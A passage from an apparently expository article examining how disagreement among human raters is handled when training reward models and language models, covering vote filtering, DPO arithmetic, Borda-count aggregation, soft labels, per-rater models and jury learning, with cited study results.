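| Majority label from five raters | 8% | 0.8% | 1 time in 25 billion |
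| Every vote, after removing the dissenters | 5% | 0.3% | 1 time in 6 trillion |

At β = 1, the model trained on every vote gives each response as often as the raters voted for it. But developers often set β near 0.1, which multiplies every reward gap by ten. The model then almost never gives the direct answer, which the minority preferred, even if the project kept every dissenting vote.

Training rarely reaches this theoretical optimum, so a real model would probably give the direct answer more often than the last column shows. The starting point also matters, but at β = 0.1 the reference model would have to write the direct answer 177,000 times as often as the refusal for the two to end up equally likely.

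Filtering can still change what the model does, because a response's score reflects many qualities. Suppose that in one pair the direct answer is also much better written, and the reward model adds 2 points for that. The direct answer then scores 0.79 points higher than the refusal if every vote is kept, but 0.94 points lower if the dissenters are removed. At β = 0.1, either gap is large enough for the model to give the higher-scoring response almost every time, so filtering reverses the model's behavior on that prompt.

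### How real reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models treat contested pairs differently from agreed ones. They trained separate models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with either merged labels or each rater's label as a separate example. They evaluated the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset, including pairs on which raters agreed.

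One kind of model predicted HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings directly. With merged labels, it gave these average gaps between the two responses:

| Type of pair | Average gap in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Raters' preferences diverged | 1.22 |
| Each response had a rater who clearly preferred it | 1.34 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.86 |

When raters held clearly opposed views on a pair of responses, the gap between the reward model's two scores was 85% as large as when raters agreed, and much larger than for ties. A language model trained on such scores has nearly as much incentive to pick a side on a divisive question as on a settled one.

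Training on every rater's label made the models less confident, as expected from the arithmetic above. For the ratings model, the average gap on pairs the raters agreed on fell from 1.57 to 0.68. For a Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref, the average probability given to the higher-scoring response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the gaps on ties shrank by a similar proportion, so the models had become less confident in general without clearly getting better at telling pairs apart.

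Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by using small gaps to predict which pairs were contested. They measured how often a randomly chosen contested pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen one that raters agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, merged labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
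| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Every model that gave one score per response did slightly worse than guessing at detecting contested pairs. So did two larger public reward models, with detection scores of 0.49 and 0.40. A score of 0.40 means that the gap between the two responses' scores tended to be larger on contested pairs than on the others. This may be because responses that differ sharply, for instance in length, give both the model and the raters more to react to.

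### Predicting a mean and a variance

The models in the last two rows of the table predict a range of opinion. The mean-and-variance model gives each response a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single score. The difference between two responses' scores also has a bell curve, and each range of differences corresponds to an answer a rater can give. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a clear preference. Training adjusts the curves until the predicted mix of answers resembles the mix the raters gave.

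A reward model with one score per response would treat two pairs identically if response A leads B by 0.3 on average in both, even if raters disagree much more about one pair. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, about three-quarters of raters should call the pair a tie, and almost nobody should clearly prefer either response. If the standard deviation is 1.5, about 21% should clearly prefer A and 12% should clearly prefer B.

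The mean-and-variance model detected contested pairs better than chance without losing accuracy. An earlier version by other researchers, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, was much less accurate, at 53% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. So part of the benefit came from using that information.

Detection scores of 0.58 to 0.65 are still modest. A developer could use these models to find batches of prompts worth reviewing again, but not to decide with confidence whether a particular pair is contested. Finding a contested pair changes the finished model only if the developer treats that pair differently.

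### Language-model judges

Developers also use language models as judges, asking them which of two responses is better or whether the two are tied. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge the same types of pairs and recorded how often it picked a winner:

| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Raters' preferences diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
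| Each response had a rater who clearly preferred it | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The judge picked a winner about as often when raters were most divided as when they agreed. When raters disagreed about a MultiPref pair with one compliant response and one refusal, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses were refusals, it favored those that proposed a solution or encouraged the user to seek professional help, and it usually marked down those that flatly stated an inability to comply.

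Scores leaned a similar way on ambiguous prompts, where responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10 and responses that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.9. When the disagreement on the most divisive WildBench prompts was about whether to comply, the benchmark's judge always preferred the response that complied.

A judge can reasonably pick a winner on a question that divides people. But using the benchmark results to choose between models is a problem, because a model deliberately trained to ask for clarification, or to refuse whenever a substantial minority would want it to, would score lower.

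### Five ways to handle disagreement

Ali and colleagues went a step further and trained language models on the ratings they had collected in the United States and Germany. They used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to be less toxic. The ratings were the same each time, but the researchers handled disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The average changes from the untrained models were:

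| Training labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each item | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each item | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each item | −0.146 |
| Only items on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and that disagreement is a useful signal. But the supplement shows that they did not match the amount of training data across methods. Keeping every rating gave them 5,475 ratings of 1,761 items. The next three methods kept one label per item, about a third as many. Full consensus would have left only about 260 items, since raters differed on about 85% of them. Its poor result could come mostly from having about a twentieth of the data, so it is weak evidence about the value of disagreement.

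Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both keep one label per item. Averaging did much better than majority voting, and nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain all of the 53%. One likely reason is that one dissenting rating still changes the average. Ratings of 1, 1 and 4 average to 2, while majority voting gives 1.

The setup also put majority voting at a disadvantage. With about three raters per item and five possible ratings, the raters will sometimes all choose different ratings. The researchers broke these ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than using one rater. The gap might be smaller in a project with only two options or with more raters.

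Another experiment tested whether the choice of raters matters when the amount of data is equal. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 0.046. These effects are fairly small, and an agreement filter would rarely remove a whole group, but the results show that changing the pool of raters can affect the finished model.

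None of these tests measured how well the models served the outvoted raters. A model can get lower toxicity ratings from GPT-4o-mini while moving further from what some of those raters wanted.

### What a single score learns from mixed raters

If raters value responses differently, a reward model with one score per response has to combine their values. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that standard training does this through a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. With enough data, the learned scores put responses in the same order as their Borda counts. Shirali and colleagues extended this result to DPO.

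This order can differ from the order of the responses' average value to raters. In an example from the paper, 90% of raters value response A at 1 and response B at 0.5. The other 10% find A offensive and value it at −10, but also value B at 0.5. The average value is −0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. But the majority's slight preference gives A about 56% of the votes, so the reward model scores A higher. It would do so even if the minority valued A at −1,000, since each of them can vote against it only once.

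The Borda count can also favor a compromise that few people want. Suppose a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. With the values Shirali and colleagues chose, medium summaries narrowly come first in the Borda count despite having the lowest average value. The example is relevant to ordinary chat data, where length was the most common cause of disagreement.

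A Borda count depends on which alternatives a response faces, so dropping contested items can change the ranking even if nobody changes their mind. Another of the paper's examples has two equally large groups of raters:

| | Value to the first group | Value to the second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If raters compare only A and B, B wins with 50.2% of the votes. Once C is included, A comes first, because A beats C more often than B does. If the project then discards the comparison between A and B as too contested, only the comparisons with C remain, in which A gets 86% of the votes and B gets 63%. The reward model therefore places A about 1.2 points above B, even though raters were almost evenly split between the two and B has the higher average value.

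Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using values estimated from the answers of political groups. For 20% of the questions, changing how often the options were compared with each other could alter the Borda ranking. These were survey questions, not chatbot responses, so the rate for preference data could be quite different.

### Why the average needs to know who voted

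Keeping every vote doesn't solve this problem if the votes are anonymous. In the example with the offensive response, A's 56% of the votes could also come from raters who all waver but lean slightly toward A, and then A, not B, would have the higher average value. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average value from anonymous votes, however many there are.

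Knowing that two labels came from the same person helps distinguish a divided population from a uniform one. If everyone chooses A 56% of the time, a person asked twice would choose it both times about 31% of the time. With the divided population, the figure is about 35%, because the 10% who object never choose A while the others choose it more often. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same rater to estimate how much preferences vary, then use that estimate to correct DPO. In their simulation, the correction moved the trained model closer to the optimum. A dataset that contains only majority labels or omits rater IDs makes such corrections impossible.

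Recovering the exact ranking by average value takes more data from each person. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) find that the number of times each person must repeat the same comparison grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two alternatives. Halving Δ therefore adds only a fixed number of repetitions.

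Even so, many projects collect too little data from each rater. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, had gathered 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user. Those votes were not repeats of the same comparison. Their result also assumes that each repeated answer is independent, but a person may remember their first answer and give it again.

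Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use an assumption about how preferences vary instead of rater information. They first show that standard training gives the most weight to raters with the weakest preferences when the differences between responses follow a bell curve. Each rater's influence is then proportional to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater picks a given response. That is 0.25 for a rater who picks each response half the time and about 0.05 for one who picks the same response 95% of the time.

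*The Sign Estimator* changes the training loss so that it counts only whether the model ranks the chosen response higher, not by how much. If preferences are spread symmetrically around their average, this recovers the correct order. In a simulation with language models standing in for people, disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The 2026 conference version also reports more accurate predictions on real human feedback.

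But the symmetry assumption fails in the case that matters most here. When a small group objects strongly to something most people mildly like, the spread is lopsided. In the example above, A has 56% of the votes, so the sign estimator would also rank A first. It corrects the weight given to confident raters in general, but on any single pair it still ranks the majority's choice first.

All of this work treats the average value as the right target. Averaging assumes that one person's 10 points can be compared with another's, and it gives people with extreme preferences a lot of influence. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that how to combine preferences is a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

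### When unanimous pairs are enough

Shirali and colleagues also have a result that favors strict filtering. If one rater from every group judges every pair, a model trained only on the unanimous judgments can recover the ranking by average value.

Suppose there are three equally large groups. Two favor response A by 1.5 points and the third favors response B by 4, so B has the higher average value. A single randomly chosen rater picks A 55% of the time. But when one rater from each group judges the pair, all three choose A 1.2% of the time and all three choose B 3.3% of the time. B therefore wins 73% of the unanimous judgments, because raters with mild preferences sometimes vote against them and raters with strong preferences almost never do.

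This works only if every group has a rater on every pair. Most projects assign a few people to each pair roughly at random, so a unanimous trio may consist entirely of majority raters. On the contested item at the start of this section, keeping only unanimous trios would triple the reward gap, from 1.21 to about 3.6. If an earlier filter had already removed dissenting raters, the gap would widen further.

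The method also discards more than 95% of the judgments in the three-group example. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, no training loss of this direct kind that uses the contested judgments is guaranteed to find the right answer. When they tried the method with three simulated groups who preferred different lengths, it raised a reward model's agreement with the average preference from 89.6% to 93.9%. But they redrew each group's choice until all three agreed, which isn't possible with real people.

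### Does filtering make reward models more accurate?

An evenly split pair is a poor training example if the dataset keeps only one label for it, because that label is effectively random but recorded as certain. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore propose removing such pairs rather than finding the true split, which would be expensive. They calculate that it takes about 97 votes to estimate an even split to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

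The filter first trains a reward model on all the data, then discards the pairs to which that model gives the smallest reward gaps, and trains a new model on the rest. The paper tests this on Anthropic-HH with three base models and reports that language models trained with the filtered data performed better, with GPT-4 as the judge, despite the smaller dataset.

The paper also reports that filtering improved the reward models' "calibrated accuracy." This metric applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the gap between a model's own scores, so it measures the model's confidence. Training on pairs with large gaps would tend to raise it even if the model didn't choose the right response more often.

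It's also unclear whether this filter removes contested pairs. Lin and colleagues' evidence is that GPT-4, judging 512 pairs 12 times each, gave more consistent answers on pairs with larger gaps. But that only measures how often GPT-4 agrees with itself. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used human disagreement, small gaps identified contested pairs no better than guessing. The filter may mostly remove pairs of similar responses, in which case its success is weak evidence about the effect of removing dissent.

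In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarization data, in which some pairs have more than 20 votes. The sets contained pairs with the highest agreement among human raters, pairs with the lowest, pairs covering a range of agreement levels, and random pairs. The model trained on the range of agreement levels was the most accurate on 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs. The model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate, which would be expected if many of their labels were nearly random.

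Agreement also affected which qualities the models learned to recognize. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of other summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
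| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The highest-agreement set worked best for factual consistency, where raters can often point to a definite mistake. It did worse on coherence and on selecting important content, which involve more judgment. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that models learn mainly superficial lessons from pairs with an obvious winner. The study covers one task and small training sets, but each condition had the same amount of data and the test set was unfiltered. It supports removing the most evenly split pairs when a project keeps only one label for each, but not removing every pair on which raters disagree.

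### Test sets filtered by the same rule

A developer who filters the test data in the same way as the training data will measure higher accuracy even if the reward model is no better. Return to the ten careful raters, with 60 shared items and 40 contested ones, and take a reward model that always picks the response most of them prefer. Its accuracy depends on the test labels:

| Test labels | Measured accuracy |
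|---|---|
| Individual votes, all items | 88% |
| Majority labels from three raters, all items | 94% |
| Individual votes, after removing the dissenters | 95% |
| Individual votes, after removing the contested items | 95% |
| Majority labels from three raters, after removing the contested items | 99% |

The model makes the same choices in every row. Much of the difference comes from the contested items, because a model that gives everyone the same answer can match at most 77% of the votes on them.

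A filtered test can also hide differences between models. If a second reward model chose at random on the contested items, it would score 77% on the individual votes across all items, compared with the first model's 88%. With the contested items removed, both would score 95%.

Low accuracy on unfiltered labels therefore does not always mean the model is bad. Zhang and colleagues scored their reward models against every rater's label, which is probably one reason even the best reached only 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2.

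## What does keeping disagreement as soft labels achieve?

A soft label keeps the minority's votes as a share of the total. On the pet item, the training target is then 0.75 instead of 1, and nobody has to decide whether the fourth rater was mistaken.

Soft labels are one tool of perspectivism, the position that subjective tasks have no single true label and that differing judgments on them should be kept as data. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* describes perspectivism as a framework and a family of methods for modeling different human perspectives, typically using unmerged labels. Perspectivists make several arguments for this position, and soft labels satisfy some better than others.

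### The case for keeping disagreement

Some tasks have no single true label. In *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), raters chose the relation that a sentence expresses between two medical terms. When a sentence linked a group of drugs to a disease in patients with kidney failure, some raters chose "side effect" and others chose "cause." Most experts could not tell which relation it expressed. Aroyo and Welty found that more detailed guidelines reduced disagreement without improving quality. For example, one set of guidelines required raters to label Monica Lewinsky as being in the capital, even though the sentence was about getting away from it.

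Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes such plausible variation from errors like slips of attention, and accepts that a single label makes sense for questions such as what the capital of Italy is. Aroyo and Welty go further and call truth outside mathematics "entirely relative," but their examples don't require that claim. Whether the drugs can cause the disease is a matter of fact, even if the wording of the sentence makes the right label unclear.

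Dissenters may also know more than the majority. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that members of a group are typically well placed to judge whether a statement about that group is harmful, because they are the most affected and probably have the most relevant experience. But they are easily outvoted. If one rater in ten belongs to the group, a random panel of five includes someone from the group 41% of the time, but the group has a majority on the panel less than 1% of the time.

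A soft label does little for these raters because it records their dissent as a small share of the vote, while the argument implies that their votes should count for more. But knowledge can also mislead raters. Aroyo and Welty's medical experts were far more likely than crowdworkers to mark a relation that they knew to be true but that the sentence didn't express.

A third, empirical argument is that merged labels make models overconfident about questions that divide people. Soft labels address this overconfidence directly.

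Finally, people's views may deserve representation whether or not keeping them makes models more accurate. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) take this position about preference data in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). No benchmark result could refute it, but it needs a moral argument about which views should be included, and they say little about that in their short paper.

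They also cite Zhang and colleagues as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are annotation errors. This seems to be a misreading, since that study's error category covered mistakes in the models' responses, not careless rating.

### How soft-label training works

Let s be the soft label for an item and p the probability that the model gives to the same answer. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is

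−s ln(p) − (1 − s) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals s. With a majority label, s is 1 and the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. For the pet item, the losses are:

| Model's probability for declining | Loss with the soft label (0.75) | Loss with the majority label (1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Raising the prediction from 0.75 to 0.95 increases the loss under the soft label but reduces it under the majority label. Some researchers instead use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant for each item and so favors the same predictions.

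Training on every vote separately is equivalent to training on soft labels. On the pet item, three votes each contribute −ln(p) and the fourth contributes −ln(1 − p), so the total is four times the soft-label loss. With n votes, it is n times the soft-label loss. If some items have more votes than others, the two methods match once the developer divides each item's loss by its number of votes.

Switching to soft labels therefore doesn't help, in principle, if a project already trains on every vote. It also doesn't help a project with one rater per item, because every soft label would be 0 or 1.

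### Disagreement in the data and in the output

Keeping disagreement in the data doesn't guarantee that it will appear in the model's behavior. DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, shows why. Let h be the amount by which training raises the log-odds of the model writing the refusal over the direct answer. With a soft label, the DPO loss is

−s ln(σ(βh)) − (1 − s) ln(σ(−βh)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

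The loss is lowest when h = ln(s/(1 − s))/β. On the contested item from the ten-rater example, s is 0.77. At β = 0.1, the direct answer almost disappears, just as it does with a reward model trained on every vote.

Soft labels can still influence the finished model in other ways. In Ali and colleagues' DPO experiments, averaging the ratings for each item reduced toxicity more than majority voting did. This is the closest evidence for soft labels in direct preference training, but the experiments averaged toxicity ratings rather than using the share of raters who preferred each of two responses. Xu and colleagues also point to some studies in which versions of DPO that handle ties explicitly improved preference learning.

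A developer may want only one final answer. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court that issues a binding ruling by majority vote but publishes the dissenting opinions, so that others can use their reasoning in later cases. Keeping individual votes in a dataset similarly lets someone check whom the majority outvoted or retrain the model under a different rule for combining votes. Pluralistic alignment addresses the separate question of whether the finished model should itself reflect several views.

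### How many raters a soft label needs

A soft label from a few raters is a rough estimate of opinion in the wider pool. If the true share is s and n raters vote independently, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a true share of 0.77:

| Raters per item | Standard error | Chance that all of them agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 27% |
| 15 | 0.11 | 2% |
| 71 | 0.05 | almost zero |

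With five raters, more than a quarter of these contested items would look unanimous. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 71 raters per item, or 14 times as many.

Aroyo and Welty suggest a smaller number of workers per sentence. When they compared 10, 20 and 30, the overall distribution of answers looked the same with 20 and 30 but different with 10. In later experiments it stabilized at 15. But the published comparison adds up the answers to 30 sentences, which hides much of the error for individual sentences. They expect the number of workers needed to depend on the subject.

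Imprecise soft labels may be good enough for training. They are as likely to be too high as too low, so their errors tend to cancel out when a model learns from many similar items. With 71,000 judgments, a developer can get precise shares from 71 judgments on each of 1,000 items, or rough shares from 5 on each of 14,200. The larger set may well be more useful for training a reward model, though Plank says the right balance between items and raters is an open question. Precision matters more when a developer wants to know whether a particular item is contested, or to test how closely a model's predictions match public opinion.

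### What a vote share leaves out

Soft labels record how many people dissented but not who. In the ten-rater example, the same two people hold the minority view on all 40 contested items. If a different pair had dissented each time, every item would still have a soft label of about 0.8. Nobody could tell from the soft labels whether the data contained two people with a consistent outlook, whom a model might serve better, or ten people with occasional unusual opinions. Reward models that predict the variance of opinions have the same limitation, because the variance doesn't show who holds which opinion.

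A vote share also hides how much people care. Xu and colleagues recommend letting raters record ties for this reason.

Soft labels also record careless answers. Suppose every careful rater prefers the same response but 15% of raters click at random, the share that the DICES team flagged as low quality. The soft label will be about 0.925, and the model will learn that about one person in 13 disagrees, even though no careful rater does. Careful raters also add noise. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023), people shown the same items again gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time.

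When a question has one right answer, merging the votes is often better than keeping a soft label, because merging cancels many individual mistakes. On contested questions, merging also removes genuine opinion. Soft labels keep both the mistakes and the opinions, so a project still has to separate careless raters from dissenters. Even Aroyo and Welty, who encourage disagreement, classify a worker as low quality who consistently disagrees with the crowd and generally agrees with nobody else.

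### Tests on hateful and offensive posts

Muhumuza and colleagues tested the claim about overconfidence using the HateXplain dataset, in which three workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 workers who had labeled at least 50 training posts, and the researchers averaged those outputs to get a prediction.

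| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when all three workers agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when workers disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on contested posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about a post that split workers between "hateful" and "offensive" | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

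Soft labels made almost no difference to accuracy but lowered the model's confidence in its mistakes. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training methods can't repair the damage. They argue that projects should instead change how they collect labels, for example by replacing the three categories with a graded scale of harm, though they did not test that proposal.

The accuracy figures are a poor test of soft labels because the researchers scored all three models against the majority label. When three workers split 2–1, another three might easily have produced a different majority. A model could match the range of opinion perfectly and still be marked wrong on many of these posts.

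The confidence figures are more relevant, but they show only modest overconfidence. A model that reproduced the vote shares exactly would have a confidence of about 0.67 on posts where raters split 2–1. The soft-label model was close to this, and the majority-label model was slightly above it. The third model's low confidence comes partly from averaging conflicting outputs. These figures cover only mistakes on one kind of contested post, and three votes per post are too few to estimate the true split well. The researchers present the extension to reward models as a hypothesis.

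Other studies found that soft labels can improve accuracy when a model also learns from the merged label. *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Uma and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to predict the vote shares as a side task, which reduced overfitting and improved performance on several language tasks. According to Plank, by 2022 training directly on unmerged labels had shown more promise for classifying images than for language, though evidence was scarce.

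### Scoring models on the whole range of answers

Plank also noticed that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still tested their models against a single label. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, had called for changing this practice. Suppose two models both favor the refusal on the contested item, one with a probability of 0.77 and the other with 0.99. They are equally accurate when scored against the majority label, but the first has a cross-entropy of 0.54 against the true vote share and the second has 1.07.

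A series of open competitions called Learning with Disagreements has moved in this direction. The first, *SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), covered language and images. The 2023 competition focused on subjective language tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and judged systems mainly on how well they matched the vote shares. In 2025, the organizers added a task of predicting individual raters' answers. None of the three competitions tested preferences between chatbot responses, so they show what perspectivist methods can do in general but not how much they would improve a reward model.

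### One output per rater

A model can learn who dissents only if its training data shows which votes came from the same person. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a classifier with shared layers that process the text and a separate final layer for each rater. A post with three votes trains only the shared layers and those three raters' final layers. The trained model can predict how every rater would judge a new post, including the many who would never have seen it.

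They tested this on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labeled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. A model trained on majority labels scored 57.3 at predicting the majority label. The model with one output per rater scored 59.5 when they took a majority vote among its predictions. Training 18 separate models took seven times as long and scored only 53.5, because each model had too little data.

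The spread of the predicted answers also tracked real disagreement between raters better than standard measures of a model's confidence did. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, it averaged 0.049 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it didn't. A developer could use the spread to send contested posts to a person for review.

This method needs many labels from each rater. On a second dataset, with 82 raters and six emotions, it beat majority labels for only two of the emotions. The researchers then dropped the 29 raters with the fewest labels, leaving those with more than 1,000 each. After that, the method beat majority labels for four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. The method is meant to preserve raters' perspectives, but this improvement required excluding more than a third of the raters because they had labeled too little,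 not because of their opinions.

Preference datasets usually have far fewer labels per person. MultiPref's 189 raters averaged about 210 comparisons each. In HelpSteer3-Preference, three answers per sample would average only about 20 per rater.

### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues designed a method for datasets like these. Their training data had about 108,000 comments with five toxicity ratings each, from 17,280 people, most of whom rated 20 comments. The model uses techniques from film recommendation systems. It combines representations of the comment, the individual rater and the groups the rater belongs to, so it can use similar people's ratings to fill gaps in one person's record.

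The person deploying the model then chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men with equal numbers from four racial groups. The system draws 12 matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median result, along with how often the verdict changed. The output is still a single decision, but that person has explicitly chosen whose views determine it.

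On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard model's predictions missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about each rater's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the individual rater's identity reduced it to 0.61. About two-thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals. The standard model's error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.87 for White raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60, which also narrowed the gap between the groups.

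Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to choose juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original dataset would imply, and they reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's decisions. Raters had disagreed more often about the comments with reversed decisions (46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest). The choice of jury therefore affects decisions, but these results can't establish whether the new decisions were better, since that depends on whose judgment ought to count.

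Fleisig, Abebe and Klein built a system that doesn't rely on a person to choose the jury. It predicts which group a comment targets, then how members of that group would rate it. On the same ratings data, it reduced the error in predicting the target group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. But when they checked 100 comments by hand, the system had identified exactly the right groups for only 58.

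Unlike Gordon and colleagues, they found that adding a rater's ID number made predictions worse, raising the error for individual ratings from 0.69 to 0.74. They had put the number in the language model's input text, and suspect that such models make poor use of arbitrary codes. The difference may come from how the two systems represented identity rather than how much identity matters.

### Privacy and the exclusion of dissenters

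Methods that keep track of raters create privacy risks that soft labels largely avoid. In the data that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein used, more than 91% of the distinct sets of answers about background and online habits belonged to only one person. Someone who knew a rater well might find that rater's record and learn how they judged hundreds of words of hateful or political material.

Collecting less information about raters reduces this risk but makes predictions somewhat less accurate. Three facts (a rater's race, which social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem) predicted ratings about as well as a full demographic profile, with an error of 0.79. Using all the demographic and survey answers reduced the error to 0.69.

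Modeling each rater separately also makes dissenters easy to find. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that a developer who wants only to predict the majority label could identify the outputs that often disagree with it and give them less weight. They say this could marginalize underrepresented views even more than majority voting does. Yet they also suggest using only the "top-performing" raters' outputs for the final prediction, because collecting many labels from each rater is expensive. If performance means matching the majority label, this would filter raters by agreement inside the model.

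Jury learning has a similar weakness, since whoever chooses the jury can leave a group out. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that organizations publish their juries and let outsiders try different ones. Publishing a jury would show that a group was left out but wouldn't prevent it. With an ordinary majority label, though, outsiders usually can't see whose votes decided the outcome.

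### Which disagreement should count?

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, support keeping disagreement but criticize several assumptions behind research on it, including the assumption that demographic groups explain most differences of opinion. Some disagreements have causes that no standard questionnaire would reveal. They cite Venezuelan workers whose "errors" in labeling images arose because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations.

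Perspectivist projects also often don't state which answers are acceptable. A picture of a painted bird could reasonably be labeled a "bird" or a "painting" but not a "cat." For hate speech or the behavior of a chatbot, the limits are much harder to set. If a project doesn't state its limits, it still sets them through its instructions, its choice of raters and its rules for removing people, but others have no explicit limits to challenge.

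Soft labels suit projects meant to collect raters' own opinions. If raters must apply a fixed rule, a soft label of 0.75 on the pet item shows only that one rater in four misapplied the rule or rejected it.

Giving every rater an equal vote is a choice about whose views matter, whether the result is a majority label or a soft one. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labeling. Untrained raters shouldn't settle a medical question by vote, but a community setting its own rules has reason to count every member. The researchers also think lived experience can qualify as expertise. Recruiting people for their lived experience can burden members of minority groups with extra work, and with repeated exposure to abuse when the material is hateful.

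They also point out that some conflicts disappear once raters can express more than a choice between two responses. One rater may choose a response because it is concise, while another may choose the alternative because it is free of discrimination. A soft label of 0.5 would record this as a disagreement, although a third response could satisfy both raters.

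## Can careless raters be removed without removing dissenters?

In the ten-rater example, the dissenter and the careless rater have the same agreement score, 59%. To separate them, a project needs evidence that doesn't depend on how popular a rater's views are, such as answers to undisputed items, answers to repeated items, records of time and behavior, and written reasons. Each kind of evidence misses some careless raters, and some kinds can still penalize dissenters.

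### Gold items that nobody disputes

On the shared items, the dissenter gives the right answer 95% of the time and the careless rater 59% of the time. If a project uses 20 such items as gold items and requires 16 right answers, about 99.7% of both dissenters and majority raters will pass, but only about 4% of careless raters.
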